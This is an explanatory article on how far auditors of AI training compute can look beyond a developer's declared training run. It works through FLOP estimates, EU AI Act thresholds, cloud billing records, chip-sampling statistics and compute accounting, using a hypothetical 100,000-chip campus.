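# How far auditors of AI training compute may examine beyond a declared training run

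## What a declared training run leaves out

An audit of AI training compute is an outside check on what a developer has reported about the compute used to develop a model. Compute is the processing that AI chips do, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. Governments care about the total because more compute has tended to go with more capable models, and because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and manage its risks, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

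A developer usually declares a single training run to the auditor, who may be a regulator, a licensed private firm or a treaty inspector. The declaration states which model was trained, on which chips, on which dates and with how much compute. An auditor can confirm all of this and still not know whether other chips in the same data center were idle, serving customers or training a second model that nobody reported. The audit's scope, meaning the chips, buildings, records and people open to examination, determines how far the auditor may look beyond the declared run.

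### Runs, chips and buildings

A training run is the computing job that turns a large body of data into a model. The model begins as a very long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The chips pass a piece of data through it, compare the output with the right answer, work backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjust the parameters slightly. They then do the same with the next piece, through a data set that may hold tens of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). Erben and colleagues put the forward pass at about two operations per active parameter for each token and the backward pass at about four, so that

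training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens.

The rule is crude but works well enough. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

AI chips are not used only for training. Harack, Trager and colleagues divide a model's lifecycle into training, fine-tuning (further shaping its behaviour) and inference (using the model) in *Verification for International AI Governance*. A data centre can switch chips between these uses, so auditors cannot tell from a chip's presence alone what it was doing a month earlier.

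No single chip could finish a large run in a useful time, so operators mount chips in servers and servers in racks, then connect the racks with a fast network. This forms a cluster, a group of chips that can work on one job. The operator may be the developer or a cloud provider that rents out the machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the cluster, which is equipment, from the data centre, which is the facility that houses one or more clusters. A campus is a group of data-centre buildings that share land, power or network links.

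A job's boundaries need not match those of a cluster or building. One cluster can run several jobs, and one building can hold several clusters. Harack and colleagues also assume that developers will be able to spread a large training run over distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. This is a deliberately pessimistic assumption to test whether their proposals survive it, rather than a finding. If it holds, small data centres matter to an audit as well as large ones.

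### What the developer declares

A declared training run is a job that a developer has reported, with its chips, dates and amount of compute. Erben and colleagues would have the developer report when it commits the chips, somewhere between a few days and two weeks before training begins. By then the developer should know:

- which chips it has allocated to each phase of training, and how many
- what share of the chips' peak speed it expects to reach, and in which number format
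- how it arrived at its compute estimate, including the model's architecture and the size of the data set
- the shortest and longest durations it has planned for
- the main milestones and the expected end date.

The next items on the list would be logs of the chips' activity and the speed the chips actually reached. Under the study's proposal, averages across the cluster would be acceptable in place of a log for every chip, because at 100,000 chips some piece of hardware fails about every half hour and individual logs become unwieldy. The list covers only the run, not the other work that the operator's machines did in the same months.

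Baker and colleagues describe a much broader declaration. Organisations would report which large clusters they own and how they use them, and would supply model weights (the trained parameters), data and code through technology that keeps the contents confidential. Failing to report a data centre's other large uses would then be a violation, whereas it may be acceptable if organisations only have to report individual runs above a threshold.

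### An example campus

In a hypothetical case, a campus runs 100,000 AI chips for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed, which is 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip. The developer declares one training run, which used 60,000 of the chips for the whole 90 days. The declaration leaves out the computation done on the other 40,000 chips.

The usual estimate multiplies four quantities: number of chips, peak speed, time in seconds and the share of peak speed achieved, which engineers call utilisation. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so:

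| | Chips | Calculation | Compute | Multiple of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared run | 60,000 | 60,000 × 10^15 × 7,776,000 × 0.4 | about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP | about 19 |
| Everything else | 40,000 | 40,000 × 10^15 × 7,776,000 × 0.4 | about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | about 12 |

These inputs are all ordinary. According to Erben and colleagues, NVIDIA's H100 chip peaks near 10^15 FLOP per second in the common 16-bit format, state-of-the-art runs usually last two to four months, and xAI's cluster in Memphis reached 100,000 H100s in July 2024. Utilisation is the least certain input, typically between 20% and 60% for language-model training. At 20%, the other 40,000 chips would still have done about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 60% about 1.9 × 10^26, as much as the declared run in the main example.

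The second row shows capacity, not evidence of wrongdoing. The EU threshold applies to training a model, not to a campus, so 40,000 chips that spent the quarter processing customers' queries would not breach it. But the same chips, training one model at the same rate, would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over a week. An auditor who sees only the declared run cannot tell these cases apart.

Some of that other work may have contributed to the declared run, since developers often use one model to write training material for another. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the computation that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters, which excludes generating general-purpose synthetic data of this kind. They concede that one of the Act's recitals lists synthetic data generation among the methods that should count. Until somebody settles the definition, an honest developer could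 use a good deal of compute elsewhere to support its declared model without reporting it.

### Correctness and completeness

A declaration is correct if the declared run took place as described, and complete if the developer left out nothing it had a duty to report. Erben and colleagues make much the same distinction between under-reporting a run's compute and not reporting a run at all. If the developer on the example campus had reported 30 days of training instead of 90, its declaration would be incorrect. If it had left out a large job on the remaining 40,000 chips, the declaration would be incomplete, even if it described the use of the first 60,000 accurately.

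Evidence that a declared training run is correct does not show that the developer declared all of its training. The most accessible check is to estimate the compute twice, once from the hardware and once from the model. Suppose the developer says that its model has a trillion active parameters and was trained on 31 trillion tokens. Six times the product is about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, which agrees with the hardware figure. Erben and colleagues note that honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two, and would treat a mismatch of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. They also acknowledge that an auditor cannot detect fraud by comparing a developer's figures with one another, because the developer supplied all of them. A replay, in which somebody reruns a sample of the recorded work to see whether it gives the declared result, would help with that. But training a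 second model on the other chips would not change the two estimates or the result of the replay.

Completeness is harder to prove because it requires showing that something is absent. Harack and colleagues observe that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but no single demonstration can prove that it lacks one. The same is true of proving that a job never ran. Their workaround relies on compute being finite. If the auditor knows how many chips exist, each job it accounts for leaves less compute for unreported ones. Compute accounting applies this idea by checking whether the declared jobs add up to all the work that a known data centre could have done. It would miss work done on chips made or installed in secret, because the total would not include them.

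Baker and colleagues, in a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews and adapts a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), divide the whole task into four subgoals:

1. Declared uses are accurate (their 1A). The developer really did the training or inference that it claims.
2. Declared uses meet the rules (1B). An accurately described run may still break a rule, for instance by using prohibited data or skipping a required test.
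3. Known data centres have no undeclared uses (2A). All large jobs on the reported clusters appear in the declarations.
4. No undeclared sites exist (2B). Nobody holds a large, unreported stock of AI chips. The subgoal also covers an unreported cluster inside a building that the auditor already knows about.

The first two claims concern what the developer declared, and the other two concern what it left out. If all four hold, no large-scale use of AI chips can have broken the rules. "Large-scale" means thousands of high-end chips working for several months, so smaller jobs are deliberately excluded. A small gap remains even at that scale, because a violator could split a forbidden job between known chips and a hidden site, with each part too small to notice. The paper suggests allowing a margin for this, such as setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the level that matters.

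A verifier cannot ensure safety by doing only one of the four extremely well. Suppose an audit would catch a falsified run nine times in ten, but an unreported run on neighbouring chips only one time in ten. A developer with something to hide will use the neighbouring chips, and the audit will catch it about one time in ten. Baker and colleagues note that this weakest-link argument assumes the alternatives take the violator about the same money and effort. They rarely do, since leaving a job off a form takes far less of both than building a secret data centre. The gap that matters most is therefore the weakest one that a violator has the means to use.

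Some audits therefore do not need all four subgoals. A customer or regulator may want to know only that a particular model was trained as its developer claims and passed a particular test, and the first two subgoals cover that. But no amount of evidence about the declared run can establish that the developer trained *no other* model above 10^25 FLOP.

### Reach and depth

The possible scopes run outward from the job itself.

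| Scope | What the auditor may examine | On the example campus |
|---|---|---|
| The run's records | Logs, dates and compute figures for the declared job | Documents about 60,000 chips |
| The run's chips | The hardware that did the declared job | The 60,000 chips themselves |
| The cluster or building | Every chip on the same fast network or under the same roof | The 60,000, and any of the others that share their network or roof |
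| The campus | Every building on the site | All 100,000 chips |
| The developer's other sites | Reported data centres elsewhere that the developer owns or rents | The campus, and chips that appear nowhere in the calculation above |
| Undeclared sites | Places with AI chips that nobody has reported | An unknown number of further chips |

The items are ordered by their distance from the run, not by how hard they are to examine. An auditor may find it easier to obtain a cloud provider's invoice for machines on another continent than to inspect the next server hall.

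An audit's physical reach is a separate choice from how much detail the auditor sees, and several recent proposals combine a long reach with very little detail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes placing network taps, devices that record the data passing along a cable, on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The auditor would receive only hashes, short codes computed from the data. These reveal nothing readable, but they allow the auditor to check later that the data the operator produces on request matches what went through the cable. The audit would therefore cover every chip in the data centre without the auditor reading any of the chips' work. The design still awaits a demonstration device, and it does not address undeclared sites.

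An electrical sensor reveals even less, because it does not register which model a chip is training or on what data. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current that AI chips (GPUs) drew while idle, training and doing inference. A statistical model fitted only to the permitted work, idling and inference, still flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. The method depends on an honest sample of the permitted work. When the operator had corrupted that sample, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarm.

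Ordinary business records fall somewhere in between. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits that would calculate each cloud customer's compute from allocation logs and billing records, using the same four-part multiplication as the example above. It adds that providers would probably have to share information, since a customer could divide its work among several of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the main limitation of such records is that they are incomplete, because each provider's data covers only its own machines and chips on a developer's own premises do not appear.

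At the other extreme, an auditor might study one model in detail without ever visiting a data centre. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes reviews in which outside assessors may examine a model's weights and internal activity, or modify the model to see how it responds. The paper recommends that the depth of a review depend on the risks and the level of assurance the audit aims for. An assessor with all of that access could understand the declared model very well and still learn nothing about the other 40,000 chips.

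### Who is asking

How much an auditor learns from any of these scopes also depends on how far it can believe the operator. Baker and colleagues allow the auditor to be a government body or a third party. Nuclear arms control has used both, since the IAEA inspects on behalf of many states and the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly.

A domestic regulator can demand documents, protect employees who report violations and penalise a company that falsifies its logs. These powers give the company's records some value as evidence, though *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, holds that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight. Records are worth much less between geopolitical rivals. Harack and colleagues design for a state that will cheat wherever it expects to get away with it, and such a state's rival has little reason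 to trust its logs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board concludes that, without cooperative access and trust, the chips and software would have to detect tampering, and several parties would have to examine both for hidden backdoors. The board reports that expert estimates of what this would take range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

The domestic regulator is also limited, in its case by territory. According to a figure that Erben and colleagues cite, about three-quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe. If the example campus is one of them, a European regulator can require the developer to document the declared run as a condition of selling the model in the EU, but it would need the operator's consent or another government's help to look at the remaining 40,000 chips.

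## The case for staying with the declared run

The EU regulates models rather than data centres, so a narrow audit suits its rules. If the regulator needs to know whether one model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the developer on the example campus can answer with records about that model. The other 40,000 chips matter only if some of their computation went into that model.

Even a second, unreported model might not break this law. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Most duties begin when a company places a model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that includes offering it through a download or a cloud service, as well as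 internal use that is essential to a service for other people. The duty to notify starts earlier, within two weeks of the company knowing that a model will cross the threshold. Auditors enforcing a treaty that limited training itself would have to account for every chip, but checks under a law about products can often wait until a model is placed on the market.

A narrow scope also protects private information. The 40,000 chips may be answering queries for a bank or running the developer's next research project, and the auditor doesn't need to see either. Even for the declared run, the auditor can do a lot with chip counts, hours and average utilisation, which Erben and colleagues consider less sensitive than the model's architecture or the size of its data set.

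Checking the declared run also takes little effort because most of the paperwork exists. Providers must already document a model's architecture, training process, compute and energy consumption, and give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request (some open-source models are exempt). Erben and colleagues expect any major developer to keep careful accounts of its compute because of what it costs. The AI Office's time is also limited. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating this threshold. An office with that many models to check can read files far more easily than it can inspect data centres.

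### Estimating one run twice

The Commission's guidelines set out both the hardware estimate and the model estimate. The hardware estimate multiplies the number of chips by time, peak speed and utilisation, as in the example campus. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. If the developer uses several kinds of chip, it takes a weighted average of their peak speeds.

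One of the Commission's examples, "Model H", is a language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s. Chip-hours already combine the number of chips and the time. With a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the calculation is

370,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP,

which the Commission gives as 6.5 × 10^23.

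A chip can typically do twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit number format as in a 16-bit one, so a developer that uses the peak speed for the wrong format will get a compute estimate that is off by a factor of two. The Commission counts operations in all formats equally.

For the model estimate, the Commission uses the same six-times formula as Erben and colleagues. Its "Model A" has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so

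6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

This method needs no chip logs, but it needs the two figures that developers guard most closely. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware estimate for that reason, and because it works for any training technique. They would still require both estimates so that the auditor can compare them. Even a narrow audit therefore requires the developer to disclose some confidential information.

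Across 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. With that much spread, some pairs of honest estimates probably differ by more than the factor of two that they give as the usual maximum. They would use the geometric mean (the square root of the two estimates multiplied together), which is within about 20% of both estimates when one is 1.4 times the other. The Commission instead lets a provider use any method, as long as the provider believes its estimate is accurate within 30%.

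Model H is a good candidate for comparing a compute estimate based on chip-hours with one based on parameters and tokens. The Commission gives no token count for it, but a billion-parameter model would need about 108 trillion tokens to use the 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP estimated from chip-hours, at six operations per parameter per token. The largest data set among the Commission's other examples has 36 trillion tokens. If Model H trained on that many, the two estimates would differ by a factor of three. That could be because the chips ran well below the assumed 50% utilisation, or because the chip-hours include work other than updating the model. An auditor could check by asking for the measured utilisation.

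A threefold gap is larger than the usual gap between honest estimates, but far smaller than the tenfold gap that Erben and colleagues treat as implausible. It gives an auditor a reason to ask questions, but not much more. The auditor could request the inputs to each formula, or make a third estimate from the electricity the run consumed.

The imprecision matters more the closer a run is to the threshold. The declared run on the example campus is about 19 times the threshold, so it would still be over if the estimate were off by a factor of two. For a model reported at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the same error could determine whether the stricter rules apply. If the auditor objects only to tenfold mismatches, a model reported at 2 × 10^24 FLOP could actually have used almost 2 × 10^25.

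### Cloud providers' records

When a developer trains on rented chips, the cloud provider also has records of the run, because it has to bill its customer and monitor its machines. Erben and colleagues would let the regulator compare these records with the declaration, a method they take from *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) by Heim, Fist and colleagues.

The provider's records help show what sort of work the customer was doing and how much of it. A customer that had tens of thousands of chips on one fast network for several weeks was probably training a large model. Measurements from the servers or the network could support a finer classification. The provider can estimate the amount of work with the same hardware formula, using the rental time and an assumed utilisation, and can improve the estimate with data about the traffic between chips.

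Erben and colleagues caution that both ways of measuring the amount give only an upper bound on the training run, because the provider measures everything the customer did or could have done. A 90-day bill for the 60,000 chips on the example campus would list 129.6 million chip-hours, enough for 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP at full speed or 1.9 × 10^26 at 40%. If the developer had declared only 10^26, the bill would not prove the declaration false, since the chips might have run at 21% of their peak, or at 40% while spending almost half their time on experiments and customers' queries.

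The bound is most useful when it is low. An H100 can do at most about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour in 16-bit format, or twice that in 8-bit. A customer that rented a million H100-hours therefore cannot have reached 10^25 FLOP on those machines, and the auditor doesn't need to examine what it used them for. The records are least useful for leading developers, the companies of most interest, because their bound will almost always be far above the threshold.

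A cloud provider's records are also weaker evidence when the provider and the developer belong to the same company. An invoice that one firm sent and another paid is decent evidence because the two firms had opposite interests in the amount. Google both trains models and rents out chips, and when one Google department uses another's machines, the record lacks that check. A developer that owns its data centres may have no outside provider. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s.

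It is unclear whether the AI Act lets the regulator demand cloud records, and cloud providers may object that they owe their customers confidentiality. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which the developer asks its cloud provider for the records and submits them as proof of compliance. This fits the narrow view well because the developer discloses records only from its own account, but a developer with something to hide can choose not to request them.

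### What counts as part of the run

An audit confined to the run still needs a definition of the run, because training a modern model involves many jobs, some of which produce data or other models that feed into the final one. The Commission's general rule is that a developer should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues propose a tighter rule, which gives the same result for ordinary training but differs in borderline cases. It covers direct updates to the model's parameters, plus any work that depends on the model's current state and would be of little use for training another model.

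| Work | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Does not count if other models could use the data |
| Generating public synthetic data | Does not count | Does not count |
| Exploratory experiments | Do not count | Do not count |
| Merging several trained models into one | The training of all of them counts | Any shared base counts once, and each model's further training is added |
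| Using existing models' parameters as the starting point for a new model | The training of all of them counts | By default, only the largest one's training counts |

The Commission gives the example of a developer that generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten. It would count the compute for generating all 100 as well as for training on the ten, whereas Erben and colleagues would count only the training, which can be much less. Suppose the generating model is the same size as the one in training and all the samples are the same length. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on one takes six, so generating the 100 samples takes 200 units of compute and training on the ten takes 60. The Commission would count 260 units and Erben and colleagues 60.

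The study's main argument for leaving synthetic data out is practical. A developer can store such data, reuse it for several models or obtain it from another company's model, whose chip use it cannot measure. One data set, UltraFeedback, drew on 17 models, many with undisclosed compute. The Commission avoids part of this problem by exempting publicly accessible synthetic data, since a developer may be unable to tell it from other public data. But the Commission's reading is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

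Reinforcement learning raises a similar issue. The model makes attempts at a task, receives a score for each and adjusts its parameters to score better. The attempts can take far more compute than the adjustments. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. An estimate that covered only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count the self-play, because the moves depended on the program's current state. The Commission's general rule supports counting it too, although the Commission exempts the compute for training a reward model, the separate model that often does the scoring. The auditor cannot simply apply the six-times formula to the attempts, because it covers only tokens the model learned from.

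Experiments are the most important exemption in principle, though not always the largest in FLOP. A developer may use a lot of compute on trial runs that teach its engineers how to train more efficiently. Neither rule counts these runs, because they benefit the final model only through what people learned from them. The Commission also excludes testing that does not improve the model.

The developer's own fine-tuning before release counts towards the training total. If another company trains the model further, it takes on a provider's duties only when it uses more than a third of the original compute, according to the Commission's FAQ. For the declared run on the example campus, a third is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so another company could use several times the 10^25 threshold to change the model and, as a rule, have no duties to the regulator. The law firm Freshfields notes that if the company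 cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff for models in the stricter category is a third of 10^25 FLOP instead.

Under the Commission's rule, then, the "run" can extend to other clusters and earlier months. Even a narrow audit covers any use of the 40,000 remaining chips to generate private training data for the declared model, but not their use for experiments. Unless the auditor can see more than the run's own records, it has to rely on the developer to say how the chips were used.

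Logs from the chips do not always help. Erben and colleagues report that current tools cannot measure utilisation separately for each process on a chip. If a chip is training one model in 16-bit format while another model answers queries on it in 8-bit, the log gives a single combined figure. The developer could put the two jobs on separate hardware, though this might slow communication, or the auditor could count everything at the faster format's peak speed and accept an overestimate. Erben and colleagues think such sharing is rare in the largest training runs, because it makes memory hard to manage. A log of total activity also cannot attribute compute to particular techniques, so they advise against exempting any technique from the count, whereas the Commission's guidelines exempt six kinds of work.

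### False figures and missing runs

Comparing the two estimates will not catch a developer that falsifies both consistently or leaves out a run. Erben and colleagues accept that direct verification would require the regulator or a trusted third party to access the hardware, for example to sample the chips' work. People who favour the narrow scope can answer that the regulator can find a dishonest developer in other ways, without opening every data centre to inspection.

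Customer identification is the most developed of these. Banks must already identify their customers to prevent anonymous money laundering, and the EU has a package of laws on this. A similar rule would make cloud providers identify anyone who rents more than a set amount of compute. They might record the customer's corporate structure, its real owners and what it wants the chips for. The regulator could consult the records when it suspected a company of selling an unreported model, or require providers to report suspicious cases themselves. The United States adopted a basic version in Executive Order 14110 of 2023, under which cloud providers were to identify foreign customers training highly capable models and report the training to the Secretary of Commerce. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

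Under such a scheme, the regulator would have a list of companies that could have trained a large model, and could question them when a model appears without a declaration. The regulator would still not know what those companies did with the chips. The scheme also would not cover developers that own their chips, and an EU rule would need foreign cooperation to reach most data centres.

The regulator can also check for unreported compute by testing how well a model performs. Larger training runs tend to produce better models fairly predictably, so a model that does much better than its reported compute would suggest deserves a closer look. This works on undeclared models as well as declared ones, and needs no confidential data. The evidence is circumstantial, though, because better data or a more efficient training method can also improve performance. The regulator also needs access to the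 model, which a developer that keeps it private will not provide.

Employees who know about a false declaration can also report it, and the Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to them. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. How much this deters a company depends on the chance of being caught. If a company puts that chance at one in ten, the percentage-based fine would cost it at most 0.3% of turnover on average, though losing access to the EU market could cost it much more.

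These measures make the narrow scope defensible for a regulator that can question staff, punish lies and test what companies sell. They are much less effective against a company that trains a model on its own chips, never releases it and has no employees willing to talk. The EU's product rules may not have required the company to report that model anyway, but finding such models could be the main purpose of an audit under an agreement that limited training itself.

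## Accounting for every chip in the declared data centre

If a treaty limited training itself, evidence about the declared run would be of little use until the auditor had also accounted for the other 40,000 chips on the example campus. Suppose all 100,000 chips on the campus are in one building, which the operator has declared.

The auditor could inspect a random sample of all the chips for traces of undeclared training, or measure the activity of the whole building and check that the declared jobs account for it. Researchers have worked out both approaches in some detail, but both depend on technology that isn't yet ready for a large data centre.

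### Shavit's design

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a system for checking chips that much of the later work builds on. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) It has five steps:

1. Each chip saves occasional snapshots. During a large run, every chip holds a slice of the model's weights in its memory. At random moments the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, pauses the work and copies the slice to the operator's storage. It also records a hash of the slice where the operator cannot change it. The timing has to be random, or the operator could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.
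2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, with the training data in order, the settings, and full copies of the weights at intervals. At first the auditor receives only hashes of these.
3. The auditor picks chips at random from a list of all the chips the developer owns. For each one it checks the serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. Inspectors can visit the building, or the operator can send the server to a neutral site with its storage removed.
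4. The developer has to match every hash to a transcript. The two sides then test the transcript on a small cluster that both trust, partly by replaying short stretches of the run.
5. Governments track each chip from the factory to its owner, so that the developer can't keep chips off the list. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training.

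A slice of weights contains millions or billions of numbers, and a different run is extremely unlikely to produce the same ones. An undeclared run would therefore leave snapshots that match no honest transcript. If the operator tampered with the chip to disable the snapshots, the inspector should find physical damage.

The developer has to keep transcripts of small runs as well as large ones, because a slice of weights doesn't show how long the run behind it lasted. A snapshot from early in a run also doesn't prove that the run exceeded the legal limit, since the developer could have stopped before reaching it. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only runs at least twice the size the auditor is looking for. The auditor can make up for this by looking for runs half the legal limit.

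Some of the technology needed to account for every chip already exists. NVIDIA and other companies make AI chips that can sign statements about the software they are running, and NVIDIA has used signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some graphics cards. Baker and colleagues report that developers have released a limited open-source version of a related tool, in which a chip certifies the code and data that produced a model. But an operator could choose not to certify a job it wanted to hide. Preventing this would require firmware that the operator cannot switch off.

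That is difficult on a machine the operator owns. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, summarised a May 2026 meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). According to the summary, security features on current chips typically give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and don't suit large-scale training.

The transcripts are closer to normal practice, since developers routinely save copies of the weights during training. Proving that a transcript is genuine remains an unsolved problem. In 2023 the available tests were rules of thumb, and researchers had already published ways to fool some of them. *AViD Workshop 2026* still lists evidence about training, such as the amount of compute used, as a direction for future research. Shavit's chip directory would extend the supply-chain checks behind American export controls, but it would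 need an international body that all sides trusted.

### How many chips to inspect

The auditor doesn't need to inspect every chip. If a share *f* of the chips did undeclared work and the auditor inspects *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

With *f* = 3% and *n* = 100, this comes to about 95%. With *f* = 1%, the auditor needs to sample about 300 chips for the same chance. The size of the data centre has little effect on these figures as long as it is much larger than the sample.

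An undeclared run could realistically use three per cent of the example campus's chips. At 40% utilisation, a developer would need about 3,200 chips, or 3.2% of those in the building, to do 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. An undeclared run at the EU's threshold would therefore be quite easy to find with 100 inspections, if the inspections worked.

The formula assumes that inspecting a chip used in a violation always reveals the violation. This isn't quite true even in Shavit's design. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a snapshot at random, about once every ten days, so about 5% of chips would have none from a given 30-day period. This lowers the chance of detection only slightly, from 95% to 94%. If half of the inspections of chips used in the violation found nothing, because of lost logs or well-hidden tampering, the chance would fall to 78%, and the auditor would need about 200 inspections to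 get back to 95%.

A developer could also use fewer chips for longer. At full speed, 314 H100s could do 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in a year but would make up only 0.3% of a stock of 100,000. Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year, or about 63 a month, would give a 90% chance of catching such a run within 30 days of its end. Training slowly doesn't help the developer much, because the auditor takes a new sample every month while the run continues. For a run about 13 times larger, 60 inspections a year would be enough.

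The chance of detecting undeclared work depends on which chips the auditor may sample. If it may sample only the declared 60,000, *f* is zero because the undeclared work was on the other 40,000, so the auditor would miss it even if it inspected all of the declared chips. If it may sample the whole building, and all of the other 40,000 chips did undeclared work, inspecting six chips would give it a 95% chance of detecting that work.

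### Adding up the work

Many older chips lack the features that Shavit's snapshots need, but compute accounting with outside sensors doesn't rely on anything inside the chips. The auditor subtracts the compute used by verified jobs from the cluster's total and examines the remainder. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the goal as showing that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

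Baker and colleagues chose to account for chips after comparing them with other inputs to AI development. Electricity is hard to hide in large amounts, but it has too many other uses. Data sets and algorithms take up very little space, and researchers can work on many things besides large models. AI chips are specialised and bulky, so an auditor can count them without looking into much unrelated activity. Power meters can still help auditors find out what the chips were doing.

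No outside measurement directly shows how fast a chip is computing. Utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the quality of the engineering. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this.

The simplest is to count the hours in which chips were active and work out how many of those hours the declared jobs should have needed:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best plausible utilisation).

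The auditor has to choose a utilisation figure, which is difficult. The declared run on the example campus took 129.6 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. If the auditor believes that a competent developer would have reached 50%, it will credit the run with only 103.7 million chip-hours. The other 25.9 million will look suspicious, even though the developer was only somewhat inefficient. At 40% utilisation, they would be enough for 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the EU threshold. But if the auditor accepts 40%, a developer that secretly reached 50% would have those 25.9 million chip-hours free for another model.

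Baker and colleagues would set the figure high, based on the best results from similar clusters. The auditor could help honest operators reach that level, perhaps with compensation, to protect them from false alarms. This would be an unusual role for an inspector, but it might cost less than arguing about missing hours.

Another method estimates the chips' total operations from their energy use. The auditor multiplies the chips' power draw at each moment by the number of operations they do per unit of energy, then adds up the products over time. The number of operations per unit of energy changes with the number format, the chip's clock speed, its temperature and how often it fetches data from memory. The same power readings might therefore fit one amount of training or a different amount of inference, and the operator would have to show that it has the results of one or the other.

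Repeated work is a particular problem for this method. Chips often repeat a calculation during training because fetching a stored result would take longer. If they repeat the whole forward pass once, the run takes eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six, a third more than the model's size would suggest. An auditor that made no allowance for repeated work would accuse an honest developer of hiding a lot of compute, while a generous allowance would leave spare compute to a developer that didn't repeat anything.

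Baker and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a maximum ratio of total to unique operations. Forbidding repetition altogether would make the accounts simpler but the training less efficient. Inference normally doesn't repeat operations in this way, so the energy method suits it better. Useless instructions in a declared job's code could also inflate its share of the account, so the auditor would have to look for them when verifying the job.

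The auditor can also check whether power use or network traffic rises and falls as the declared job should make it. The auditor could predict this pattern by modelling the job or running it on similar chips, and hours that fit the prediction count as explained. This would help to catch a developer that had found an unexpectedly efficient way to train, because the new method might change the pattern. Nobody yet knows how hard it would be to run a job in fewer hours while keeping its pattern the same.

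A few ordinary electricity meters can measure a whole data centre, but their readings include the cooling, the network and every other machine. Meters on each server give a smaller error. Measuring each chip separately is the most precise option but may require changes to the server's design. Wherever the meters are, inspectors would need to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and could compare the readings with the building's cooling equipment and heat output.

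### Idle chips, other jobs and other customers

The example campus has 216 million chip-hours to explain over 90 days. A hypothetical account might look like this:

| Entry | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| All 100,000 chips for 90 days | 216.0 |
| Declared training run | −129.6 |
| Idle chips and repairs | −16.4 |
| Declared inference | −52.0 |
| Scientific simulations | −6.0 |
| Small customers with no duty to report | −8.0 |
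| Unexplained | 4.0 |

At 40% utilisation, the unexplained 4 million chip-hours would allow about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over half the EU threshold. A run at the threshold would take about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 3.2% of the total, so the combined errors in the account must stay below that to rule one out. This is demanding, because a 5% error in the declared run's hours would nearly reach that limit on its own. Ruling out an undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP is much easier, since it would take almost a third of the building's capacity.

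Idle chips are the easiest entry to check, because a chip with no work draws much less power than a busy one. As long as the meters cover every power supply, the auditor can exclude idle chips by counting only active hours. A chip that spends half its time waiting for data still counts as active, and the wasted time lowers the utilisation figure.

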